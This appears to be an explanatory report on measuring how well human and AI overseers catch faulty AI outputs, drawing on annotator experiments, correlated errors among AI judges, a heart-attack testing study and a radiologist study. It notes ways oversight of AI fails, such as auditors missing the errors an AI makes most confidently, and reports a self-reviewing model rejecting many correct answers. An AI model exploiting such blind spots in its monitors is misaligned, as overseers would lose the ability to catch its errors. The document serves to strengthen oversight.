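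*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, with five annotators for each quote. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions significantly changed which labels people chose. Language models also scored significantly higher against the majority labels of the assisted annotators than against the labels of people working alone, because the models' suggestions had influenced the labels used to grade them. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so neither measure would have exposed the problem.

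*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that AI-suggested labels for ambiguous video clips made annotators more consistent with one another without moving them away from the consensus of people who had worked unassisted. This is good evidence that the suggestions did not introduce a new shared bias in that task. It does not show that the annotators were accurate, because the unassisted group may have had its own bias.

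AI judges are not a substitute for independent people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people. To express how much independent information such a panel contains, Kohli used the formula

effective number of raters = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

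where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly less than a simple majority vote (72.0%), though on another dataset it did slightly better than the majority. Kohli puts the effective number for panels of ten people at between 4.0 and 5.8. That figure is less certain, because it comes from labels drawn at random from the pool of 100 and not from ten actual people followed across the items.

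More capable models seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could pick the better of two responses. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

### Trusted answers, models of dependence and mixed panels

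The most direct remedy is a set of items whose answers the team already knows. If A, B and C each judged 100 such items, A would score about 90%, give or take 6 points, which is far from the method's estimate of 75%. B and C would both be wrong on about 15 items, instead of the 6 expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each judge's accuracy and to find shared mistakes. They also used 100 trusted items from each dataset to choose between majority voting and several alternatives that discount redundant votes. This procedure chose majority voting on each of eight datasets of factual claims, so the more elaborate methods may rarely be worth using.

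A second approach includes the dependence in the statistical model. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together, so that the model need not count two redundant votes as two independent ones. This worked better than the classical methods on three real datasets, covering relevance, toxicity and summaries.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, apply the idea to repeated checks of a single label. Suppose a reviewer is four times as likely to approve a correct label as a wrong one, and the label starts with even odds of being correct. Three approvals from independent reviewers raise the odds to 64 to 1. If all three reviewers respond to the same irrelevant cue, such as the length of an answer, the second and third approvals add no information and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that someone who assumes independence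 can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label this way. Their system tracks both explanations, that the label is correct and that a shared bias favours it. It can also stop asking for approvals and request a new label or a final ruling by an arbiter. In conditions where shared bias made repeated inspection unreliable, tracking the two explanations jointly reduced the expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. The gain is small, and the system needs to know in advance how the bias affects reviewers.

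Votes alone cannot show how raters' errors depend on one another. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without limits on how raters' errors depend on one another, a panel's answers are compatible with every possible share of faulty items, from 0% to 100%. The raters might all be responding to something unrelated to the truth, such as fluency, and their votes would then look the same however many items were faulty. The result holds even if the analyst assumes that faulty items attract at least as many flags as sound ones. A model of dependence must therefore rest on assumptions or outside evidence, and trusted items are the most obvious source of that evidence.

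Choosing different kinds of raters can reduce the dependence itself, but the obvious kinds of variety do little for AI judges. Kohli found that a panel with only the best model from each developer had an effective size of 1.9, even less than the full panel. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones. On one dataset, however, this mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Extra independence helps little if the new judges are much less accurate. In a human panel, it probably helps most to vary what the reviewers have seen, with some of them judging before they know the AI's answer.

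### Correcting a measured error rate

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the figure that a company publishes about its AI. Let p be the true share of faulty outputs, D the reviewers' detection rate and F their false alarm rate. The share of outputs that they flag, m, contains both real faults and false alarms:

m = p × D + (1 − p) × F, and therefore p = (m − F) / (D − F)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) uses an equivalent formula for AI judges, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to human judges. Of the two overseers compared earlier, the first had a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and flagged 16% of the 1,000 outputs. The second had rates of 40% and 2%, and flagged 5.8% of the same outputs. An uncorrected report would give one of those flagged percentages as the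 AI's error rate. The formula gives an error rate of 10% in both cases, calculated as (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 for the first overseer and (0.058 − 0.02) / 0.38 for the second.

The correction makes the result less precise. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are a random sample, and the team estimated the first overseer's rates on 100 faulty and 100 sound items with known answers. The corrected error rate is then 10%, give or take about 10 percentage points by Choi and colleagues' formula. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, because most outputs are sound. With 1,000 sound test items, the margin falls to about 5 points. Checking more of the AI's outputs would not narrow the margin this much, because it would not improve the estimates of the overseer's rates.

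Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works if faults are more common in the test set than in ordinary work, provided that reviewers detect them equally well in both. If reviewers do worse on some kinds of output, such as long answers, the team should estimate the rates and apply the correction separately for each kind. If reviewers can give more than two verdicts, the team uses a full table of error rates, like the anaesthetists', instead of D and F.

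If the team does not know the reviewers' error rates, the formula has no unique solution. A reviewer who flags 16% of outputs might be raising only false alarms about a perfect AI, or might be catching two fifths of the faults, with no false alarms, when 40% of outputs are faulty. Choi and colleagues conclude that when the reliability of the labels is unknown, an AI's accuracy is generally "not point identified" from one human label per output, unless the team adds assumptions, repeated labels or expert rulings. Even partial knowledge of the error rates narrows the range. If the team knows only that this reviewer's detection rate is at least 70% and false alarm rate at most 10%, then between 7% and 23% of outputs are faulty, according to bounds derived by Chen and colleagues.

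Many statistical auditing methods treat the human as correct, as Choi and colleagues do except in an appendix. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its procedure sends an AI's decision to a human auditor whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, spot-checks a random share of the rest, and adjusts the threshold according to the errors found. Over time, this holds the share of the AI's errors that no auditor sees near a chosen limit, without assumptions about how the errors arise. However, it assumes that auditors notice and correct every error they see. If the limit is 10% and auditors catch 70% of the errors they see, then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, of the AI's errors get through. The result could be worse if auditors tend to miss the errors the AI makes most confidently. Spot-checks would then find few errors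 among confident decisions, so the threshold would fall and auditors would see fewer of those decisions.

### Collecting verdicts that the method can use

An AI review team that wants to estimate error rates from disagreement needs at least three reviewers for each item in a random sample, and preferably a fourth to check for shared errors. It should draw the reviewers for each item at random from the whole team so that each reviewer shares items with many colleagues. For each verdict, it has to record who gave it, what kind of item it was, and whether the reviewer had already seen the AI's answer or a colleague's verdict. As in a noise audit, the team should hide the AI's answer from a random subset of reviewers. It should also not count that answer as a vote. If the reviewers who see the answer agree with one another much more than those who don't, the team should not pool the two groups.

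Even if the team relies mainly on disagreement, it should include some items with known answers. In the three-rater example, 200 shared items without known answers would estimate A's accuracy to within about 11 points either way, and it would take about seven times as many items to match the precision that known answers give. When no known answers are available, a low estimated accuracy is a reason to test that reviewer on items with known answers, because the reviewer may be the only one who notices an error everyone else accepts.

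## Emergency doctors and missed heart attacks

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with fixed formulas for predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his conclusion that the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 suitable studies he found. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert was in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie, even though the experts had extra information in most of the studies.

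Knowing that a formula is more accurate than an expert on average is not enough to identify which of the expert's decisions were wrong. Suppose a formula is right about 80 of 100 patients and a doctor about 70, and they disagree about 30. The formula must then be right about 20 of those 30 patients and the doctor about 10, so marking the doctor wrong at every disagreement would be a mistake a third of the time.

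Sorting out the 30 requires finding out what happened to the patients. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) did this for emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a heart attack. They used an algorithm to find groups of patients whose treatment looked mistaken, then used health outcomes to determine whether it was.

### The decision and the data

The heart attacks in the study come from a sudden blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. A doctor who suspects one can order a stress test, which checks for signs of a blockage from outside the body and costs about $4,000. The doctor can instead order catheterisation, an invasive procedure that costs about $28,000 and carries a small risk of stroke, but lets a cardiologist open the blockage with a stent during the procedure. Unnecessary testing wastes money and exposes healthy people to risk, but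 blockages go untreated when doctors test too little.

The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to one large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out people aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as advanced cancer, who might gain little from invasive treatment. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of the tests led to a stent or open-heart surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this second percentage the yield.

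The algorithm estimated the chance that a test would lead to treatment. It used 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, such as earlier diagnoses, past laboratory results and the symptom a nurse noted at triage. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients and report most results for the remaining quarter. They trained it on test results because, as Obermeyer and Mullainathan argue in the slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, software that learns from human judgements reproduces human errors on a larger scale.

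Test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, so this is a case of selective labels. The study therefore needed different kinds of evidence for tested and untested patients.

### Tests that found little

The outcome is known for tested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer sorted these patients into fifths by predicted risk and calculated each group's testing cost per year of life gained.

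| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year | Share of all such patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing cost $89,714 per life-year on average, below a common limit of $150,000 for good value, but about 62% of the tests exceeded that limit. The calculation assumes, based on clinical trials, that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%. With any figure from 20% to 30%, the cost per life-year stays above the limit for the lowest three groups in the table and below it for the highest two.

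The algorithm only sorted the patients. If it had sorted them badly, the five groups would have had similar yields, and none would have stood out as a waste of money. A poor algorithm can therefore leave doctors' errors undetected, but it cannot easily make errors appear where there are none, because the yields come from real tests. The researchers could therefore use the algorithm without assuming that it was right. They did have to judge the groups on patients the algorithm had not learned from, since otherwise some groups would have stood out by chance.

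### What the doctors knew and the algorithm did not

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but the decisions not to test the rest were not necessarily errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) calculate in their appendix that if the algorithm's predictions were right, 2,797 of the untested visits would have led to treatment, compared with 255 of the tested ones, and doctors would be missing 91.6% of all heart attacks. They treat this figure as a sign that the algorithm overestimated the risk of untested patients.

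They checked by adding data the doctors had seen from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In the emergency department, 29.4% of patients had an ECG. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with a particular warning sign on the ECG were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested. Their tests were also 25 percentage points more likely to lead to treatment, so doctors who departed from the algorithm because of this sign had good reason to.

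The researchers then built a new model that included the tracing. Predicted risk fell for about 98% of patients with a tracing, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The original algorithm had learned from tested patients, whom doctors had chosen partly because of what they saw at the bedside, and an untested patient with the same medical record is usually healthier than a tested one. The researchers also gave the new model each patient's testing status and trained it partly on untested patients' outcomes, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, treating the original algorithm as the standard would have overstated the doctors' errors, and the tracing is only one of many things that a doctor can see and a medical record leaves out.

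### Heart attacks among untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead counted how many untested patients, within the next 30 days, were diagnosed late with a heart attack, had a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or died. They left out patients whose records showed that the doctor already knew of heart damage, since the doctor might have had a reason not to test them. They compared the rate of these events with a 2% threshold, taken from the rules hospitals use to decide whom to test. They claim only that doctors accept this threshold and so would not knowingly leave a riskier group untested, not that it is ideal.

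Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. The rate was 15.6% in the tenth with the highest predicted risk, though that group contained fewer than 100 visits, and 8.3% in the two highest tenths combined. A table in the appendix gives 5.9% for the same two tenths, still about three times the limit.

People with long medical records also die of other causes, so the deaths alone would prove little. But 4.9% of the untested patients in the highest-risk quarter had a dangerous heart rhythm or a heart attack confirmed by a blood test.

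These events show that the patients were at high risk, but not that a test would have helped, because a doctor might have recognised the danger and judged the patient too frail for treatment. To address this, the researchers used two cheap tests, the ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors order them on the slightest suspicion of a heart problem, even for patients who cannot have surgery, because the results guide medication and monitoring. If a patient received neither a full test nor an ECG, probably nobody suspected a heart problem. Among such patients in the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% had an event within 30 days. For those without a troponin test, the figure was 6.6%.

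The first of these figures is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper describes both figures as significantly above 2%, but the appendix gives 4.2%, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, for a nearly identical group without an ECG. A true rate of 2% could produce that result by chance. The figure for patients without a troponin test is more reliable.

### Patients who arrived on different shifts

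Differences between shifts provide the strongest answer to the objection that doctors knew something the data lacked. Triage nurses influence whether a doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that a patient was sweating. Some shifts therefore test more than others, and patients don't choose their shift.

Doctors might leave high-risk patients untested only when they can see that testing would be useless. Comparing tested patients with untested ones could never rule this out, because the two groups would differ in what the doctors saw. A better comparison is between all high-risk patients who arrived on high-testing shifts and all those who arrived on low-testing shifts. Both groups should contain the same mix of frail and robust patients, whatever the doctors noticed about them. The main difference is that more patients in one group were tested. If the additional tests were useless,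 both groups should be equally healthy a year later.

Among patients in the highest-risk group, one-year mortality was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower for those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones. (Another passage of the paper gives 2.6 points and 34%.) Averaged across patients of all risk levels, arriving on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to health. A hospital that looked only at that average would have concluded that it could safely cut testing.

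This comparison assumes that the shifts differed only in testing. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer add that a triage team that gave better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too, and they found no sign of that. But the comparison can't rule out that teams quick to spot heart trouble also got high-risk patients medication or monitoring sooner, which would have helped those patients without any additional test.

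The estimate is also imprecise. An average shift saw 62 patients and led to about two tests, so chance alone would make testing rates vary by about 2.1 percentage points between shifts. The actual variation was 2.3 points, so real differences between shifts were small. The statistic behind the mortality result, which measures how much more a high-testing shift helps as predicted risk rises, is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.20. Its 95% confidence interval, from about −0.82 to −0.04, only just excludes zero. Additional testing therefore probably saved lives among high-risk patients, but the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than 32%. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts would have left untested.

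### Too few facts and too much chest pain

To find out what the doctors were getting wrong, the researchers fitted formulas with different numbers of variables to the test results, then checked how well each predicted the results and the doctors' decisions about whom to test. The formula that best predicted the results used 224 variables, but the one that best matched the decisions used only 49. The additional risk information in the larger formula clearly helped predict which tests would find something, but it had no measurable relation to whom doctors tested.

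Doctors gave most of the 49 variables roughly the right weight. Their main fault was to ignore many small signs that matter in combination.

Chest pain was an exception. At the same predicted risk, patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms in general, and especially to those typical of a heart attack. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance. Of the high-risk patients who went untested, 99.4% were in the fifth of patients whose risk was most understated by typical heart attack symptoms.

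The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the evidence that errors occurred, because here predicted risk is the standard of comparison. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the patterns suggestive. They found that the overweighted symptoms did not help predict test results once predicted risk was taken into account, but they could check this only in tested patients. In one appendix analysis, chest pain did add about 3 percentage points to the chance that a test would lead to treatment, a result of borderline statistical significance. That would justify only a little of the additional testing. The patterns also describe the hospital's doctors as a group, so an individual doctor's habits may be quite different.

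### Why "test less" would backfire

Doctors on low-testing shifts cut useful tests almost as sharply as useless ones. They tested the lowest-risk patients 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts, a fall of 87%. For the highest-risk patients, the rate fell from 32.3% to 5.8%, or by 82%. A hospital manager who sees that most tests find nothing is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by telling everyone to order fewer. That would work if doctors ranked patients correctly by risk and merely tested too far down the list.

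Weekends have a similar effect. Many American hospitals don't staff their cardiac testing facilities on Saturdays and Sundays, and patients usually have their test the day after they arrive. In national data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, patients who arrived on a Friday or Saturday were 18% less likely to have a test. The reduction was about the same for low-risk and high-risk patients.

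In the terms used for overseers, telling doctors to test less changes their threshold but not their skill. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that a better policy would cut testing by 47% but give 29% of the remaining tests to patients who currently get none. The cost per life-year would fall from $89,714 to $59,390.

The study did not try out a correction. It suggests showing doctors the predicted risk while they decide, using the predictions in training, or tying payments for tests to each patient's risk. Doctors with more years of practice tested fewer low-risk patients and more high-risk ones, so experience may help, although this is only a correlation. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) says that economists have made progress in understanding doctors' decisions, but that the use of this knowledge to improve health care is still limited.

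### Where the outcomes fall short

Both outcome measures have gaps, and most of them make the doctors look better than they were. If cardiologists sometimes put in stents that patients don't need, the measured yield of testing is too high and the study undercounts wasteful tests. Apart from deaths, the researchers could see later heart problems only if the patient returned to the same group of hospitals, and a large unaffiliated hospital is two blocks away. Some untreated blockages also cause harm only after the study's 30-day cutoff.

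The Medicare data are some evidence that the hospital was not unusual. By the same $150,000 limit, 52.6% of tests in the Medicare data were wasteful, and missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of the number doctors ordered. But those records contain no ECGs or laboratory values, so the researchers could not repeat the check for patients whom nobody suspected of having a heart attack.

The method evaluates groups of decisions and can't identify which individual decisions were mistakes. If 8% of an untested group go on to have a cardiac event, 92% do not, and the doctor who sent one of them home may have had good grounds. Even a bad outcome may be due to bad luck. A hospital could use these results to change how it teaches or advises its doctors, but not to discipline a doctor over a single patient. Scoring individual judges against an algorithm requires further assumptions, which researchers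 have examined most closely in bail decisions.

### Delayed outcomes for AI review

A team that reviews AI output can track what happens after reviewers accept it. If reviewers approve code written by an AI agent, the team could record whether anyone reversed the change, issued an emergency fix or reported a security hole within 30 days. An insurer whose staff approve AI-drafted letters could record upheld complaints and corrected payments.

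The team should choose the time window and the highest acceptable rate of such events before it sees any results. It should confirm each event from a second source, since programmers sometimes reverse a sound change. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, for example, accepted a billing code for a heart attack only if a blood test supported it. The team also has to look for failures that nobody reports, such as customers who leave without complaining. The researchers similarly used Social Security records to find patients who had died at home.

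Almost any score, including the AI's confidence in its output, can be used to choose which groups to examine, provided that the score uses only information from before the review and the AI does not influence whether a later event counts as a failure. If 16 of 200 accepted outputs in one group led to a confirmed incident, the rate would be 8%, give or take about 4 percentage points. This would be clearly above a limit of 2%, regardless of how the AI or the reviewers rated those outputs at the time.

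It also helps to log small signs of a reviewer's suspicion, such as opening a file, running a test or asking a colleague, which would serve the same purpose as the ECG in the hospital. A reviewer who looked closely and then accepted a risky output may have had a reason that the records don't show, whereas one who did none of these things probably never noticed the risk.

An AI review team can also choose at random which batches of accepted outputs get many full checks and which get few, then compare the later incidents. A hospital would find it hard to justify choosing at random which patients to catheterise. With random assignment, the team would not need to assume that the batches were alike, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to assume for shifts. It could also make the checking rates differ by much more than the triage nurses did.

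## Radiologists reading chest X-rays: separating low skill from caution

If one overseer flags 6% of the AI outputs in a shared queue and another flags 24%, the second may be more cautious or may be worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. New instructions about how much suspicion justifies a flag can correct too much caution, but they do little for someone who can't tell the outputs apart and needs training, more time or different work. Three economists found a way to separate caution from low skill in the records of American radiologists, even though those records don't show which diagnoses were false alarms.

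### The ROC curve

Each overseer can be shown as a single point on a graph, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. If an overseer's threshold changes but their skill does not, the point moves along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Someone who flags nothing is at the bottom left, with 0% on both axes, and someone who flags everything is at the top right, with 100% on both. In between, lowering the threshold raises both rates. The curve flattens towards the right because a sensible overseer flags the most suspicious items first, so each further flag is less likely to catch a fault.

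A person who flags at random falls on the straight diagonal between the corners. A more skilled overseer has a curve further above the diagonal, and so can catch more faults at the same false alarm rate.

The table shows overseers A and B from the earlier example and a third, C. Each reviewed 1,000 outputs, of which 100 were faulty.

| | Flagged | Faults missed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
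|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer B | 58 | 60 | 40% | 2% |
| Overseer A | 160 | 30 | 70% | 10% |
| Overseer C | 240 | 34 | 66% | 19% |

A and B are on the same curve, with a d′ of 1.8. C's d′ is only 1.3, although C flags the most and so might look the most vigilant. If A lowered their threshold until they raised as many false alarms as C, A would catch 83% of the faults, compared with C's 66%.

### Comparing flags with misses

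Computing the last two columns of the table requires knowing which outputs were faulty. A team often knows only how many items each overseer flagged and how many of the accepted ones later turned out to be faulty. Those two counts can be enough to detect a difference in skill.

Suppose two overseers would rank the same items in the same order of suspicion and differ only in threshold. The more cautious one flags everything the other flags, and some more. Each additional flag either catches a fault, which reduces the misses by one, or hits a sound item, which leaves the misses unchanged. Therefore

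−1 ≤ (difference in misses) / (difference in flags) ≤ 0

The same limits apply to people on the same ROC curve who rank individual items differently. A flags 102 more items than B and misses 30 fewer, so the ratio of the change in misses to the change in flags is about −0.3, which a difference in caution could produce. C flags 80 more than A and also misses 4 more, so C must be less skilled unless the difference is due to chance or to harder items. If the ratio were below −1, the overseer with more flags would be the more skilled one. Any ratio between −1 and 0 doesn't show which overseer is more skilled.

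### Pneumonia in veterans' hospitals

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, derived this test and applied it to radiologists. They started with 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, taken between 1999 and 2015. After exclusions, they compared 3,199 radiologists on 4.66 million X-rays.

The study counted a patient as diagnosed if the records showed pneumonia within 12 hours before or after the X-ray order. It counted a miss if the records showed no pneumonia in that window but a veterans' facility diagnosed it between 12 hours and ten days after the order. A radiologist's miss rate is the number of misses as a share of all their patients. Because the treating doctor also influences the diagnosis, the study measures how much the choice of radiologist changes the joint decision.

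Misses become apparent because untreated pneumonia gets worse, but false alarms usually stay hidden. About 93% of diagnosed patients received a suitable antibiotic, and when a treated patient recovers, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. This is another case of the selective labels problem, so the researchers needed a test that uses only flags and misses.

The test also requires radiologists to see similar patients. Hospitals typically sent each X-ray to whoever was on call, so Chan and colleagues compared radiologists working at the same place and adjusted for the hour, weekday and month.

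Pneumonia diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile to 12.3% for one at the 90th. Miss rates, ranked separately, ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude the third of X-rays that doctors ordered for reasons such as a broken rib, and adjust for pneumonia that developed later. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more, with about 29 additional misses for every 100 additional diagnoses (a ratio of +0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.35). If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Assuming equal skill would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with it.

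A radiologist with sicker patients would also have more diagnoses and more misses. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 facts about each patient and X-ray order. These facts strongly predicted whether a patient was diagnosed but hardly predicted whether the radiologist had a high diagnosis rate. In the full sample, radiologists with high diagnosis rates did have slightly sicker patients. This imbalance almost disappeared at the 44 of 104 local units where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists, and the ratio there was higher, at +0.34. None of the 1,024 combinations of adjustments the researchers tried brought the ratio close to zero. Sicker patients are therefore unlikely to explain it.

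### Estimating each radiologist's skill and caution

The ratio shows that skill differs but not by how much. To estimate that, Chan and colleagues built a model in which each patient's illness lies somewhere on a bell curve, and patients beyond a fixed point have pneumonia. The radiologist forms an impression of the illness from the X-ray. The correlation between impression and illness, α, is the radiologist's skill. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, which they choose to minimise

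false alarms + β × misses

where β is the number of false alarms that the radiologist considers as bad as one miss. Each pair of α and β implies one diagnosis rate and one miss rate, so the two observed rates determine the two unknowns.

Average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9 between the same percentiles. If all radiologists had average skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. If they instead all gave misses the same weight relative to false alarms, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, and the variation in miss rates would not change significantly.

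The model also estimates the hidden false alarms. It implies that for every 100 patients with pneumonia, radiologists miss about 19 and wrongly diagnose about 127 others. The estimate of 127 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 44. Once X-rays ordered for unrelated reasons are excluded, the data alone show only that between 1.5% and 7.4% of patients had pneumonia. The model's estimate is 5.1%.

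It also implies that about 70% of the recorded misses were cases that no radiologist could have caught, because the pneumonia developed or became visible after the X-ray. A hospital that blamed the radiologist for every recorded miss would therefore usually be wrong. Radiologists can still be compared with each other, because such cases should be about equally common among everyone's patients.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. Each radiologist contributes only one point on the graph, so the model infers the rest of their ROC curve from the assumed bell curves. The model also assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. If a radiologist sets a poor threshold because they overestimate their skill, the model attributes that threshold to an unusual β. The main version assumes that skill and β are unrelated across radiologists, but the findings were similar without this assumption.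 They were also similar among patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals, and when a case counted as a miss only if the patient returned ill enough to be admitted.

More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read a larger share of chest X-rays. They also wrote shorter reports but spent longer on each one, so the model's measure of skill may partly reflect effort.

### Why a less skilled overseer may be right to flag more

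If a missed fault does 6.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, then under the bell-curve model behind d′, A would do the least harm by flagging about 206 of the 1,000 outputs, and C by flagging about 240. A would miss 23 faults and C would miss 34. Both give the two errors the same weight, but C is unsure about more of the outputs and has good reason to flag the doubtful ones. C therefore flags more outputs but still misses more faults, as the less skilled radiologists did. In *Missed diagnoses*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Gentzkow remarks that a doctor often needs great skill to decide against a test or treatment.

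The conclusion depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If they did equal harm, A should flag about 53 outputs and C only about 22, because most of the outputs C flagged would be sound.

*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* reports a small parallel among six examiners who looked for malignant tumours in a salivary gland. The two with the lowest d′ (0.97 and 0.83, compared with 2.52 for the best examiner) were the only two who leaned towards calling a tumour malignant. Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, and the weaker examiners may not have chosen their thresholds deliberately.

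Chan and colleagues simulated requiring every radiologist to use the same threshold, which in their model means the same diagnosis rate. On a scale where 0 is the present and 1 is a world without errors, the result was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. The estimated harm from equal rates is therefore tiny and may be zero. Near the best threshold, an additional flag does about as much good as harm, so small shifts in the threshold matter little. Even thresholds tailored to each radiologist's skill gained only 0.004, and the researchers note in their Microeconomic Insights summary, *The role of diagnostic skill*, that these would be difficult to introduce because skill is often unobserved.

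Improving skill achieved much more than setting a common threshold. Raising everyone in the bottom quarter to the 25th percentile gained 0.059, and raising everyone in the bottom half to the median gained 0.144. Combining the impressions of two radiologists gained 0.348 on the assumption that their errors are independent, so the real gain would probably be smaller. A common threshold did better than training only when the radiologists as a group weighed misses very differently from the way society would want.

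### Rejection targets for AI reviewers

Organisations that use AI often already have the data to set a target for how often reviewers should reject its decisions. In *Human review*, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) tells them to log when reviewers override an AI decision and why. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing a reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and points out that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. It also recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch. Comparing the override rate with the error rate works as a warning sign, but the override rate is much less useful as a target.

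Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of outputs and a manager tells all three overseers to reject 10%. The target would help B, who is skilled but has too high a threshold, to catch 56 faults instead of 40. A would also catch 56, down from 70, and C would catch 41, down from 66. C would raise 115 fewer false alarms but miss 25 more faults, which would do more harm overall if a miss is 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. All three would have the same rejection rate, so the manager could no longer tell from it that C was different.

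A target that rewards more rejections lets people raise their detection rate by rejecting indiscriminately. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found a similar problem in language models that reviewed answers and sent the rejected ones back for revision. A model that reviewed its own answers caught the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but did improve accuracy, with 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates, because a high correction rate need not mean good oversight.

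### What random assignment of items would allow

An AI review team can assign items to reviewers at random, separately for each type of item and each week. Every reviewer then gets about the same share of faulty items, and the team does not have to argue, as Chan and colleagues did, that the assignment was nearly random. The team should record every verdict, including acceptances, and every fault that later appears in an accepted item.

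Random assignment also limits the possible hidden outcomes. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains, an outcome hidden by one person's decision might have been visible if someone else had handled the case. B, who flags the fewest items, missed faults in 6% of the outputs, so at least 6% must be faulty. At most 11.8% are faulty, which would be the share if all of B's flags were correct. Since A's items contain about the same share of faults, A's 30 misses imply a detection rate between 50% and 75%.

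The team can do better than the hospitals by rechecking random samples of both flagged and accepted items. Whoever rechecks them should not know what the AI or the reviewer decided. A flag then counts as a false alarm only if the recheck finds the item sound, not because it contradicts the AI. The team can then measure both error rates and place each reviewer on the graph without modeling how the reviewer thinks.

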